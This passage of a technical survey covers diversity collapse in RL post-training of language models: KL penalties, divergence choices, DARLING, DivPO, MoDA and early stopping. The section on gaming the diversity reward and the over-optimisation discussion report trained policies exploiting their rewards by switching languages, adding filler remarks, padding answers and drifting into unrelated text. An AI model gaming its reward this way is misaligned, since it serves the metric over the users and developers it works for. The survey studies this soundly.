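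Later comparisons are less favourable to Clip-Cov. Li, Li and colleagues got an average of 42.3% with it on six mathematics tests, compared with 42.5% for plain GRPO. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy for a 3B model, but in the 7B run its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as answers grew to the length limit and stopped giving a final result. Nearly every answer was then wrong, so most groups had no differences in reward to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of many training runs, recommends Clip-Cov but reports that it slows some collapses without preventing them.

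### Does higher entropy mean more distinct answers?

If a model chooses evenly between two methods at the first token of a 100-token solution and every later token is fixed, its average entropy is only 0.007 nats per token, even though it uses both methods. A model that always uses the same method but chooses evenly between two synonyms at every token has an average entropy of 0.69 nats, a hundred times higher, even though all its solutions are the same in substance.

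The experiments also give little reason to treat entropy as a measure of variety. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the methods' rankings by accuracy and pass@64 didn't match their ranking by entropy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7B model still solved 71% of MATH-500. NVIDIA's researchers found that a tighter lower clipping bound raised entropy without improving learning. DMPO ended with lower entropy than GRPO but found better solutions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which minimising entropy improved performance.

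These results mostly concern accuracy, but Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in Olmo 3's Think models. During the RLVR stage, diversity of wording (EAD) fell on nearly all tasks, while diversity of meaning (embedding distance) rose slightly on average. Falling entropy is still a useful warning that a policy may soon stop exploring, but a developer who wants varied answers has to compare the answers themselves.

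### Keeping the penalty and moving the reference

NVIDIA's researchers kept the KL penalty. They suggest that dropping it makes sense mainly for base models that have had no SFT. Their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could already write coherent reasoning, so it was worth keeping the trained model close to it. They set beta to 0.0001 and combined the penalty with DAPO's dynamic sampling and an upper clipping bound of 0.4.

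In long runs, a fixed reference model holds back progress because the KL term grows as the policy moves away from it. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser, which otherwise carries over running averages of past gradients. NVIDIA's training took eight stages and about 16,000 GPU hours, with resets when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When NVIDIA extended the first stage without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. Average single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding. Each reset changed both the reference and the optimiser, so these runs don't show how much each change contributed.

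At this setting the penalty is very weak. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the weight on each token's gradient, which apart from clipping is roughly

A + beta × ( π_ref / π − 1 )

If a token's probability has fallen from 50% to 0.1%, the second term is 0.05, while advantages are typically around 1. The two terms would match only if the token's probability fell by a factor of about 10,000. NVIDIA's researchers still report that this small penalty slowed the loss of entropy compared with GRPO without it.

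For variety, resets have a cost, because any answer that the policy has lost by then is missing from the new reference too.

### Other divergences

Developers can also keep a penalty but change the divergence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, did this for DPO. Their method, f-DPO, covers any penalty of the form

D_f = Σ π_ref(y) × f(u), where u = π(y) / π_ref(y)

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL divergence, often called reverse KL, and −log u gives forward KL. Another choice gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. The loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l is

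−log σ( beta × [ f′(u_w) − f′(u_l) ] )

where f′ is the derivative of f. For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1, and the formula becomes ordinary DPO. For forward KL it is −1/u. The derivation requires f′ to be undefined at zero, which ensures that the best policy never drops an answer completely.

If the preferences imply a reward gap of 1 and beta is 0.1, the bracket must equal 10. With reverse KL, the odds of the preferred answer must then grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. With forward KL, if the preferred answer keeps its reference probability, the rejected one only needs to fall to an eleventh of its reference probability. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report that the choice of divergence involves a trade-off between alignment with preferences and diversity, with reverse KL at the less diverse end. Forward KL doesn't remove the trade-off, and its optimum can also collapse.

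Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, applied the idea to RLVR in a method called DPH-RL:

1. Sample eight answers to each training problem from the starting model.
2. Set aside the problems that it nearly always solves, meaning at least six times out of eight for Llama and seven for Qwen.
3. On all other problems, train on the reward alone, with no penalty.
4. On the problems set aside, ignore the reward and penalise divergence from the starting model, using its stored correct answers.

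With forward KL, the last step amounts to SFT on the model's own earlier answers. The policy keeps training on these stored answers even after it stops producing them, whereas a penalty computed on the policy's samples would miss them.

The table shows the share of problems that each model solved at least once over repeated attempts. Bird and Spider test models on database queries, with 16 attempts per problem. The mathematics rows average several tests with 8 to 64 attempts. The first four rows use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the last uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

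| Test | Starting model | GRPO, no penalty | DAPO | Reverse KL | DPH-RL, forward KL | DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 75.0 | 67.7 | 69.0 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 72.4 |
| Spider | 93.2 | 80.6 | 76.7 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| Mathematics, after database training | 60.4 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 48.5 | 61.0 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics, Llama | 55.1 | 51.8 | – | 49.6 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen | 65.4 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

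DPH-RL did best on problems unlike its training data. On Bird, which resembles the training data, every method in the table scored below the starting model at 16 attempts, although single-attempt accuracy rose from 42% to around 60%. Applying both the reward and the penalty to every problem raised the Bird score at 16 attempts to 76.6%, above the starting model, but single-attempt accuracy was lower than with plain GRPO.

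DPH-RL also changes which problems get a reward, so its lead over the reverse-KL run doesn't prove that the choice of divergence caused it. Better evidence comes from varying alpha, a parameter that moves the divergence from reverse KL at 0 to forward KL at 1. As alpha rose from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, the Spider score rose from 80.1% to 82.5% to 83.6%, and forward KL reached 85.7%. Li, Zhou and colleagues also report that a model trained with reverse KL wrote solutions in one style, while one trained with forward KL used several.

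DMPO, the method of Li, Li and colleagues, gives each answer in a sampled group a target share proportional to exp(reward / s), where the scale s works best near 1. It then computes the shares that the policy gives those answers, using the average log-probability per token so that long answers aren't penalised for their length. It adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss. For four answers with rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0, the target shares at a scale of 1 are 36%, 33%, 18% and 13%. Since even the answer with zero reward gets 13%, the method still needs the GRPO term to favour good answers.

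Li, Li and colleagues tested 7B models on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. They scored each solution against one from a conventional solver and gave invalid solutions zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on the text version and 43.1% on the version with pictures, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. The average on mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

The DMPO paper describes its squared difference as an approximation to forward KL, but the approximation is close only when the two sets of shares are nearly equal. Reverse KL has the same approximation in that case, so the gains don't show that forward KL is better. The paper's main scores measure solution quality, not how many different solutions the model can find. Like MARA and IPS-GRPO, DMPO can't bring back an answer that has disappeared.

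### Does dropping the penalty cost variety?

The closest test in RLVR is in the DPH-RL table, which compares GRPO without a penalty to reverse KL. The penalty helped on Bird, made no difference on Spider and hurt on mathematics after database training. With Qwen it made almost no difference. The comparison is cleanest for Llama trained on mathematics, because all runs used the same clipping bounds. The penalty lowered the average there by 2.2 points. About two thirds of that gap comes from the 2025 AIME, where the model with the penalty solved three fewer problems out of 30, a difference that could easily be chance.

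Other results also conflict. NVIDIA's small penalty preserved entropy, and stronger penalties kept more distinct paths in the path-finding experiments by Wang, Shen and colleagues. But Shah and colleagues got their best accuracy on code prediction with no penalty. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models also kept most of their variety without one, though they changed little during training. These studies used different models and measured different things. None of them trained a full-sized model twice with RLVR, changing only the KL penalty, and counted the distinct correct approaches in its answers.

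## Mixing in other rewards

Developers can also leave the KL penalty as it is and change the rest of the training objective. "Reward mixing" can mean adding a pretraining loss to RLHF, summing several quality scores, or rewarding diversity directly. The first two serve other purposes, so any help they give against diversity collapse is a side effect.

### Adding a pretraining loss

RLHF made OpenAI's early instruction-following models, InstructGPT, worse at several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) calls this an "alignment tax" and describes a repair named PPO-ptx, which keeps training the model on pretraining text during RLHF:

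J(π) = average of [ R(x, y) − beta × log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + gamma × average of log π(t)

The first average is over the policy's answers y to user prompts x. The second is over passages t from the pretraining data, and gamma sets its weight. When gamma is 0, this is ordinary RLHF.

PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on every benchmark, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored higher than its base model, GPT-3. It still scored lower than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Human labellers liked its answers about as much as those of the ordinary RLHF models. Raising beta instead lowered the reward much more and never fully restored the two reading scores, even with GPT-3 as the reference model.

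These results don't show whether answers to the same prompt stayed varied. The closest evidence comes from bias tests, which compare the probabilities a model gives to two versions of a sentence but don't measure the variety of the text it writes. The PPO-ptx model split probability between the versions about as evenly as GPT-3 did, but less evenly when instructed to be respectful.

There is also little reason to expect a large effect, because the extra term trains the model to predict Internet text, while collapse appears in answers to users' requests. A model can produce varied Internet text and still give similar answers to requests. For example, Fortier and colleagues found that a friendly opening phrase was enough to make a base model's metaphors converge on rivers.

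*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of an old component and a new one to analyse how old and new behaviour compete. Under supervised training, if 10% of the data comes from the old component, the best model keeps 10% of its probability there. In reinforcement learning with the policy as the first argument of the KL divergence, replaying old samples leaves the average gradient unchanged, but keeps the old component from disappearing when small batches happen to miss it. To protect variety on users' prompts this way, a developer would have to replay varied answers to such prompts.

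*Safe RLHF* (2023) comes closer to that, though for a practical reason. It had no access to the pretraining data, so it computed the extra loss on example answers from an SFT dataset. This would preserve variety only if the examples were varied. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) kept the original pretraining loss to protect language skills and knowledge. Some models may not need the extra loss. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Anthropic's models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on nearly all benchmarks after RLHF without it.

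Replaying old data can even help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that small models used their fine-tuning data up to 1.87 times as efficiently when generic text was mixed in. This figure does not measure the variety of the models' outputs.

Some reasoning-model researchers have tried a related mixture, in which the policy learns from expert solutions during reinforcement learning. The papers on two such methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, emphasise that entropy stays higher than with reinforcement learning alone, though this wouldn't prove that the methods gave more distinct answers. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that doing SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, neither mixed method got above 30% of the training reward in 500 steps, while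 the reinforcement learning stage of the sequential run started at about 60%.

### Summing several quality scores

A developer may want answers to be good in several ways, such as helpful and harmless, and may have a separate reward for each. The simplest approach is a weighted sum:

R(y) = w × R1(y) + (1 − w) × R2(y)

Adding other rewards to the original still gives a single number for each answer, so the best policy under a KL penalty has the same exponential form as with one reward. Mixing rewards may therefore not preserve variety, even though different answers can be good in different ways.

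Suppose answer A is detailed but long, and answer B is brief but vague. A scores 1 for detail and 0 for brevity, and B scores 0 and 1. The reference model gives them equal probability. With equal weights, both answers score 0.5 overall, and the best policy keeps the even split. With weights of 0.55 for detail and 0.45 for brevity, A leads by 0.1. At a beta of 0.05, the odds of A over B are exp(0.1 / 0.05), or 7.4 to 1, so the policy produces A 88% of the time. At a beta of 0.01, the odds are 22,000 to 1.

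Tuning the weights is therefore a poor way to keep both answers. At beta 0.05, the odds stay within 2 to 1 only if w is between 0.483 and 0.517. Even if a developer found the right value for this prompt, other prompts would need different weights because their answers would have different scores.

An exact tie between A and B doesn't guarantee variety either, because a compromise answer, C, may have a higher total reward than either. If C scores 0.6 for both detail and brevity, its total is 0.6 for any weights. With equal weights and equal reference probabilities, the best policy at beta 0.05 gives C 79% of the time and A and B about 11% each.

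Using different rewards for different tasks doesn't solve diversity collapse, since each answer still gets one score. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an RLHF run that used verifiers on some tasks and reward models on others. The entropy of the responses fell continuously during training.

Constrained weighting replaces the fixed weights with a target, such as maximizing detail while keeping average brevity at or above 0.4. The training code raises the weight on brevity when the policy misses the target and lowers it when the policy exceeds it. If A and B were the only possible responses, a target of 0.4 on a single prompt would force the policy to give B at least 40% of the time. But the average usually covers many prompts, so the policy can meet the target by always giving A on some prompts and always giving B on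 others.

Another option, known as rewarded soups, is to train a separate model on each reward from the same starting point and then average the models' weights. This lets developers change the balance without retraining. Its effect on variety depends on what averaging does to the outputs. If it acts roughly like averaging the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, the result for the best policies is

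π_1(y)^w × π_2(y)^(1−w) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( [ w × R1(y) + (1 − w) × R2(y) ] / beta )

The averaged model is the policy that training on the weighted sum would have produced, so it would collapse in the same way. Keeping both models and picking one at random for each request would preserve more variety. With a 55–45 choice between a model that nearly always gives A and one that nearly always gives B, users would see A about 55% of the time, compared with 88% for the averaged model.

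### DARLING: multiplying quality by diversity

If variety matters, the reward can include it. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for exploration and reports more variety in wording and meaning at a similar level of quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, reward differences in meaning more directly. Their method, DARLING, works on the groups of answers that GRPO already samples:

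1. Sample eight answers to a prompt and score the quality of each with a reward model or a checker.
2. Use a trained classifier to decide, for every pair of answers, whether they mean the same thing.
3. Give each answer a diversity score equal to the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.
4. Multiply quality by diversity, and use the product as the reward.

Suppose six of the eight answers compare time to a river, with a quality of 0.9 each. One compares time to a thief, with a quality of 0.8, and one is off topic, with a quality of 0.1. Plain GRPO would reinforce the river metaphors but barely reinforce the thief metaphor, whose quality is just above the group's average of 0.79. Under DARLING, each river metaphor differs from only two of the seven other answers, so it earns 0.9 × 2/7, or 0.26. The thief metaphor and the off-topic answer differ from all the others, so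 they earn their full 0.8 and 0.1, and the policy moves towards the thief metaphor.

The reward for an answer falls as the answer becomes more common, so training can settle on a mixture of answers. In the earlier three-answer example, with rewards of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2, training without a KL penalty balances at 44% A, 56% B and no C. A and B then both receive an average reward of 0.44, while C's reward would be at most 0.2. Because the classifier groups answers by meaning, the mixture is of different ideas, whereas MARA's target is spread evenly over strings of text.

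Another weakness of multiplication, shared with inverse probability scaling, is that the result depends on the zero point of the quality scores. If a reward model added 10 to every score in the metaphor example, the off-topic answer would receive 10.1 and each river metaphor only 3.1.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. They compared DARLING with GRPO, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), and a version of GRPO that gives unlikely answers a higher reward. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard columns show win rates in percent, judged by GPT-4o. The Arena-Hard column covers only creative writing. The last column counts answers with distinct meanings on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts.

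| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 54.4 | 4.34 |
| GRPO favouring unlikely answers | 45.6 | 59.5 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B before training | 44.6 | 17.7 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3 | 89.7 | 2.31 |
| GRPO favouring unlikely answers | 69.5 | 84.2 | 3.15 |
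| DARLING | 80.4 | 91.2 | 4.26 |

For the 8B model, GRPO removed more than half of the distinct answers, while DARLING kept them all and scored higher on quality. Much of the quality gain can be explained by a separate change to GRPO, although the paper suggests that rewarding diversity improves quality by encouraging exploration. GRPO normally divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, which magnifies small, noisy differences, and DARLING leaves this step out. In the paper's ablations, removing the step from plain GRPO raised AlpacaEval to 52.6% and Arena-Hard to 68.1%, most of the way to DARLING's scores.

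The gain in variety depends on the diversity reward, since GRPO without the division still gave only 2.28 distinct answers. The division also affects variety, and DARLING with it gave 3.35. The count of distinct answers is close to what DARLING optimises, because Li, Zhang and colleagues trained their classifier on the human annotations collected for NoveltyBench.

One example from the 70B model shows how responses can change when the count rises. A user asked which shop to try first for a leather wallet and wanted one suggestion without the reasoning. Before training, the model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time adding a few sentences of justification despite the user's request.

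For mathematics, Li, Zhang and colleagues had to train a second classifier on a Llama model's judgements of whether two solutions were equivalent. On four competition benchmarks, DARLING raised average pass@1 over GRPO by 3.5 percentage points for a 4B model and 1.9 points for a 14B model. Pass@128 rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. The larger gains in pass@128 suggest that the attempts were more varied, but they don't establish that the models used more methods per problem.

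### DivPO: rare good answers against common bad ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how training pairs are chosen but keeps the reward and the DPO loss the same. Standard DPO with a reward model samples several answers, prefers the one with the highest score and rejects the one with the lowest. DivPO instead prefers the most unusual answer in a high-scoring pool and rejects the most common answer in a low-scoring pool. If the scores for a prompt run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, the high-scoring pool contains answers scoring at least 7 and the low-scoring pool contains those scoring at most 3.

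The developer must choose a measure of how unusual an answer is. Lanchantin and colleagues tried the model's own probability for the answer, the frequency of its words, and the judgement of a larger language model. A threshold of 0% gives ordinary DPO, and raising it gives more weight to variety.

They first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The model produced the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. All correctly formatted answers counted as equally good, so both pools contained every valid answer, and training made common answers less likely. After training, they drew 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of different values by the number of valid answers.

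| Model | First names | Cities | Occupations | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 14% | 28% | 46% |
| Online DPO | 12% | 3% | 11% | 100% |
| Online DivPO, by word frequency | 52% | 45% | 65% | 99.8% |

"Online" means that the model generated new training pairs as it learned. The paper's abstract reports a 45.6% improvement in variety, which is the difference in percentage points between online DivPO's average of 54.1% and online DPO's 8.5%. DivPO produced over six times as many different values. The comparison with the starting model understates the gain, because more than half of that model's answers were invalid, which left a smaller sample with fewer repeats. However, the training signal and the test both count strings, so a misspelt or invented city would count as a new one.

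The second task was to list five words for a story with a given title. With a threshold of 30%, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, while the reward fell by 6.4%. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's 16 lists contained 31 distinct words and DivPO's contained 58. The model's own probability worked best as the measure of rarity. It increased the number of distinct words by 35% over the starting model, at higher quality, compared with 2% when a language model judged rarity.

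Most of this variety didn't carry over into full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues gave the word lists to the original Llama model and had it write a paragraph from each. With the same threshold, stories based on DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's. The abstract's 74.6% increase in "story diversity" refers to the five-word lists. Counting distinct words is a weak test for stories, since Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training can make stories more varied in wording but more alike in meaning.

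When its good and bad pools are separate, DivPO never directly lowers the probability of a common good answer, because that answer is never the rejected one in a training pair. The answer becomes less likely only if rare good answers gain probability at its expense. Online training helps because the most unusual good answer changes as the policy does.

### MoDA: one model with several roles

DARLING and DivPO try to make a model's ordinary answers more varied, which is unwelcome when a user wants one reliable answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) avoids this with mode-conditioned reinforcement learning. Its method, MoDA, trains a single model to answer differently depending on a system prompt, which ranges from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Without a role, the model is supposed to behave normally. The roles have no descriptions, so any differences between them have to develop during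 training.

For each training prompt, the model writes one answer in each role. The reward adds a quality term, a diversity term and several penalties. The diversity term is the embedding distance to the nearest of the other five answers, which prevents one strange answer from making the whole group look varied. An answer gets this term only if it passes a quality gate, set from five answers that the starting model wrote to the same prompt:

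threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If those scores have a minimum of 2, an average of 5 and a maximum of 8, an α of 0.5 puts the threshold at 3.5, so an answer can pass the gate despite scoring below the starting model's average. Above the threshold, the separate quality term gives a bonus that levels off, so the policy gains little from slightly improving an already good answer. The penalties cover excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role.

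The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on 10,000 prompts, with a 4:1 ratio of general instructions to open-ended requests. For comparison, the paper retrained DivPO and DARLING. It trained DARLING twice, once on the same prompts and once on the WildChat prompts that DARLING's developers used. The table gives average accuracy on seven general tests, average embedding distance on four open-ended tasks, and quality scores on three of those four. HypoBench asks for hypotheses that explain a dataset, and PreScience asks for a new research idea based on earlier papers.

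| Model | General accuracy | Embedding distance | NoveltyBench quality | HypoBench quality | PreScience quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.9 | 0.164 | 4.58 | 4.03 | 4.25 |
| DARLING, same prompts | 57.9 | 0.312 | 5.24 | 3.44 | 2.33 |
| DARLING, WildChat prompts | 62.7 | 0.229 | 4.00 | 3.73 | 4.03 |
| DivPO | 66.2 | 0.271 | 4.87 | 3.89 | 3.96 |
| MoDA | 73.2 | 0.419 | 5.47 | 3.80 | 3.96 |

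MoDA had the most variety on average and the best general accuracy. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, it gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the starting model. On PreScience, it barely helped, raising embedding distance from 0.155 to 0.176.

More than four fifths of the ten-point rise in general accuracy comes from two tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, where the starting model scored only 48% and 22%. Much of the improvement may come from further training of any kind, because DARLING and DivPO also raised both scores considerably. With reasoning switched on, MoDA averaged 76.8%, only one point above the starting model's 75.8%.

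Some of the variety comes from the numbered role prompts and needs no training. On held-out open-ended requests, the trained model's embedding distance was 0.482, which the paper reports as 77% higher than the starting model's with role prompts. This implies that role prompts alone give a distance of about 0.27, roughly double the starting model's 0.132 without them and about equal to DivPO's 0.274. Training on quality alone left the model less varied than role prompting did, so the further gain seems to need the diversity reward.

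### Gaming the diversity reward

A policy trained for variety will produce whatever the reward counts as variety, including variation that nobody wants. Li, Zhang and colleagues showed this by replacing their classifier with the share of four-token sequences that appear in only one answer of the group. On mathematics problems, the policy learned to switch languages and add remarks about how hard the problem was. Pass@1 fell to 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO and 26.9% for DARLING with its classifier. On general prompts, the same measure did not clearly harm quality but gave only 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49.

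Measures of meaning are harder to exploit, but it can still happen. When MoDA trained Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, embedding distance on the held-out requests reached 0.909, while quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Unrelated texts would give a distance close to that, which is suspicious for answers to the same question. Another example in *Forty Shades of Blue* asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles also named five other books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus* and *The Night Tiger*, but the answers aren't all equally good.

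Models can exploit the quality score too. MoDA's reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and a version trained from GLM-4-9B, another open model, learned to begin with needless phrases about being a model. Removing these openings from its NoveltyBench answers raised their quality score from 2.7 to 3.3, still below GLM-4-9B's 4.1 before training.

The usual solution is to reward diversity only when an answer is good enough. DARLING multiplies the quality and diversity rewards, MoDA uses a gate, and DivPO uses quality thresholds. In MoDA's ablations, rewarding diversity alone produced the most variety, but accuracy collapsed when the model answered in its roles. Adding the quality and diversity rewards without a gate produced modest variety at a diversity weight of 1. Weights of 10 and 100 produced much more variety but reduced accuracy in the roles.

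Li, Zhang and colleagues found a smaller difference between adding and multiplying the two rewards. The model gave 5.23 distinct answers and won 53.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons when they added the rewards, compared with 5.49 and 55.2% when they multiplied them. They had first rescaled both rewards to the same average and spread, which would explain the smaller difference. A plain sum can work if its parts are on comparable scales, but it can still score a very unusual bad answer above an ordinary good one.

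A gate protects only the kinds of quality that its reward model measures. In the MoDA paper's reruns, training with DARLING on WildChat lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 82% to 55%. Its average accuracy barely changed because its scores on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA rose. The MoDA paper proposes a rival method and ran this comparison on a model that the DARLING paper hadn't used, so the settings may have been poor. Even so, a reward model that scores chat answers wouldn't necessarily register such a loss, and the DARLING paper's tests of its chat models focus on open-ended prompts and writing.

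### Choosing what counts as different

Developers must also decide which differences matter in each application. DivPO counted names and cities in one task and used token probabilities in another, and DARLING needed separate classifiers for chat and mathematics. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that it is generally hard to tell whether two answers differ in meaning, so in mathematics it compares only the final answers. This takes little compute and is hard to game by rewording, but it can't distinguish two correct solutions that use different methods.

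Varied final answers are more useful on problems the model hasn't solved yet, where trying different ones improves its chances. The same paper found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers even on those problems, because the policy's concentration on single answers to problems it could solve carried over to problems it couldn't. Rewarding different final answers addresses that loss directly, but doesn't restore different approaches to solved problems.

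*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes learning the diversity measure from people. Annotators see two pairs of policies and decide which pair is more diverse, and a model learns to predict behaviour in a way that matches their judgements. This removes the need to write a definition for every task, but it still requires new judgements when the relevant differences change. For example, a novelist may want different plots, while an advertiser may want different slogans for the same plot. The policy could still game this measure, because it would train against a learned approximation of human judgements.

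As with MARA and inverse probability scaling, these rewards can't act on an answer the policy never produces. *Forty Shades of Blue* notes that MoDA uses no outside data, so the starting model limits the variety it can reach. Small groups of samples also usually miss rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 6% of groups of six and 8% of groups of eight. For its five-word lists, DivPO sampled 100 answers to each prompt before training, which gives such an answer a 63% chance of appearing.

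## Stopping training early

Early stopping ends training before the policy reaches its optimum. The KL divergence from the starting model usually grows over a run, so an earlier version of the policy is closer to that model and tends to keep more of its variety. The developer gives up any improvement the remaining steps would have made.

### The procedure

The right stopping point is hard to know in advance, so a developer can train past it and then go back:

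1. Save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
2. Draw several answers from each checkpoint to the same held-out prompts, which the policy never trains on.
3. Estimate the KL divergence from the starting model on those answers.
4. Score the quality of the answers with something other than the training reward, such as human raters, and measure their diversity.
5. Keep the last checkpoint within a chosen KL budget, or the one with the best quality.

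A developer who cares about variety could instead keep the best checkpoint whose diversity is above a chosen minimum. Either way, early stopping is limited to the policies reached during training, so if variety disappears before the answers become good, no checkpoint will have both good and varied answers.

### Why quality has a peak

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed early on, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), that more optimisation can make a language model worse. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising them to different degrees against the same reward model, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually they tended to like the summaries it favoured less than the ones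 it didn't. One heavily optimised policy wrote long, poor summaries full of quirks, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

This comparison varied beta, not stopping time, so it shows the danger of over-optimisation but doesn't test early stopping. It also doesn't show how variety changed, because the raters judged individual summaries.

Human judgements are expensive, and locating a peak precisely takes many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained a policy against a proxy with PPO and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers were really improving.

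The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL(policy ‖ starting model)

R is the improvement over the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. The slope of this curve is a − b log d − b, which is zero at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

At that point the improvement is b × d. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.5, the improvement peaks at 1.36, when d is 2.7 and the KL divergence is 7.4. By the time the divergence reaches 55, the policy is no better than when training started.

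The curve is quite flat near its top. For any a and b, a policy gets 95% of the peak improvement at half the peak's KL divergence, and 85% at a quarter of it. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so under this law a developer could stop after half the steps needed to reach the peak and lose only 15% of the gain in quality. The law probably fails very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

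The position of the peak depends on the reward model. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, which moves the peak to a higher divergence. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

A KL budget chosen for one method may not suit another. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the starting model, or 1.8 for best-of-16, and reinforcement learning diverged far more to reach the same gold score. Chaudhari and colleagues note that researchers commonly compare variants of reinforcement learning at a fixed KL distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn against doing this across different optimisation methods, because a large change to the policy may not affect the reward, and a small, well-aimed one may change behaviour a great deal.

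### Is a KL penalty the same as stopping early?

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. The gold score depended only on how far a policy had moved from the starting model, and the penalty made the run settle closer to that model. They call this effect "akin to early stopping" but caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

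This finding is only about gold reward, because they didn't measure diversity. Two policies with equal gold reward and equal KL divergence can still differ greatly in diversity. Suppose a reference model compares time to a river half the time and splits the other half evenly among 50 other metaphors, all equally good. One policy always uses the river, and another uses only the other 50 metaphors, each equally often. Both policies earn the same reward and have a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, from the reference model, even though the second uses 50 times as many metaphors.

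At a given KL divergence, the policies in the experiment that were trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but the same gold scores. Testing whether they also differed in variety would require comparing several answers per prompt from a penalised policy and an early-stopped one at the same divergence.

### Stopping DPO

DPO over-optimises too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes on the Reddit summarisation data with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, while SLiC stops pushing them apart once the gap is large enough. For each method and size, they tried seven values of beta and had GPT-4 compare the models'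 summaries with the reference summaries.

Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With a small beta, most of the largest models peaked within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse. Finishing the epoch could therefore produce a policy that is worse and further from the reference model than an earlier checkpoint. IPO was less prone to this, and the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was more prone to it.

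The loss and the share of preference pairs that the model ranks correctly are two stopping signals that take little compute to track during a DPO run. For a model of a given size, however, neither was closely related to summary quality, so the developer has to generate answers from each checkpoint and have someone judge them.

Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the peak is better established than the exact shape of the curve around it.

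### How large a KL budget?

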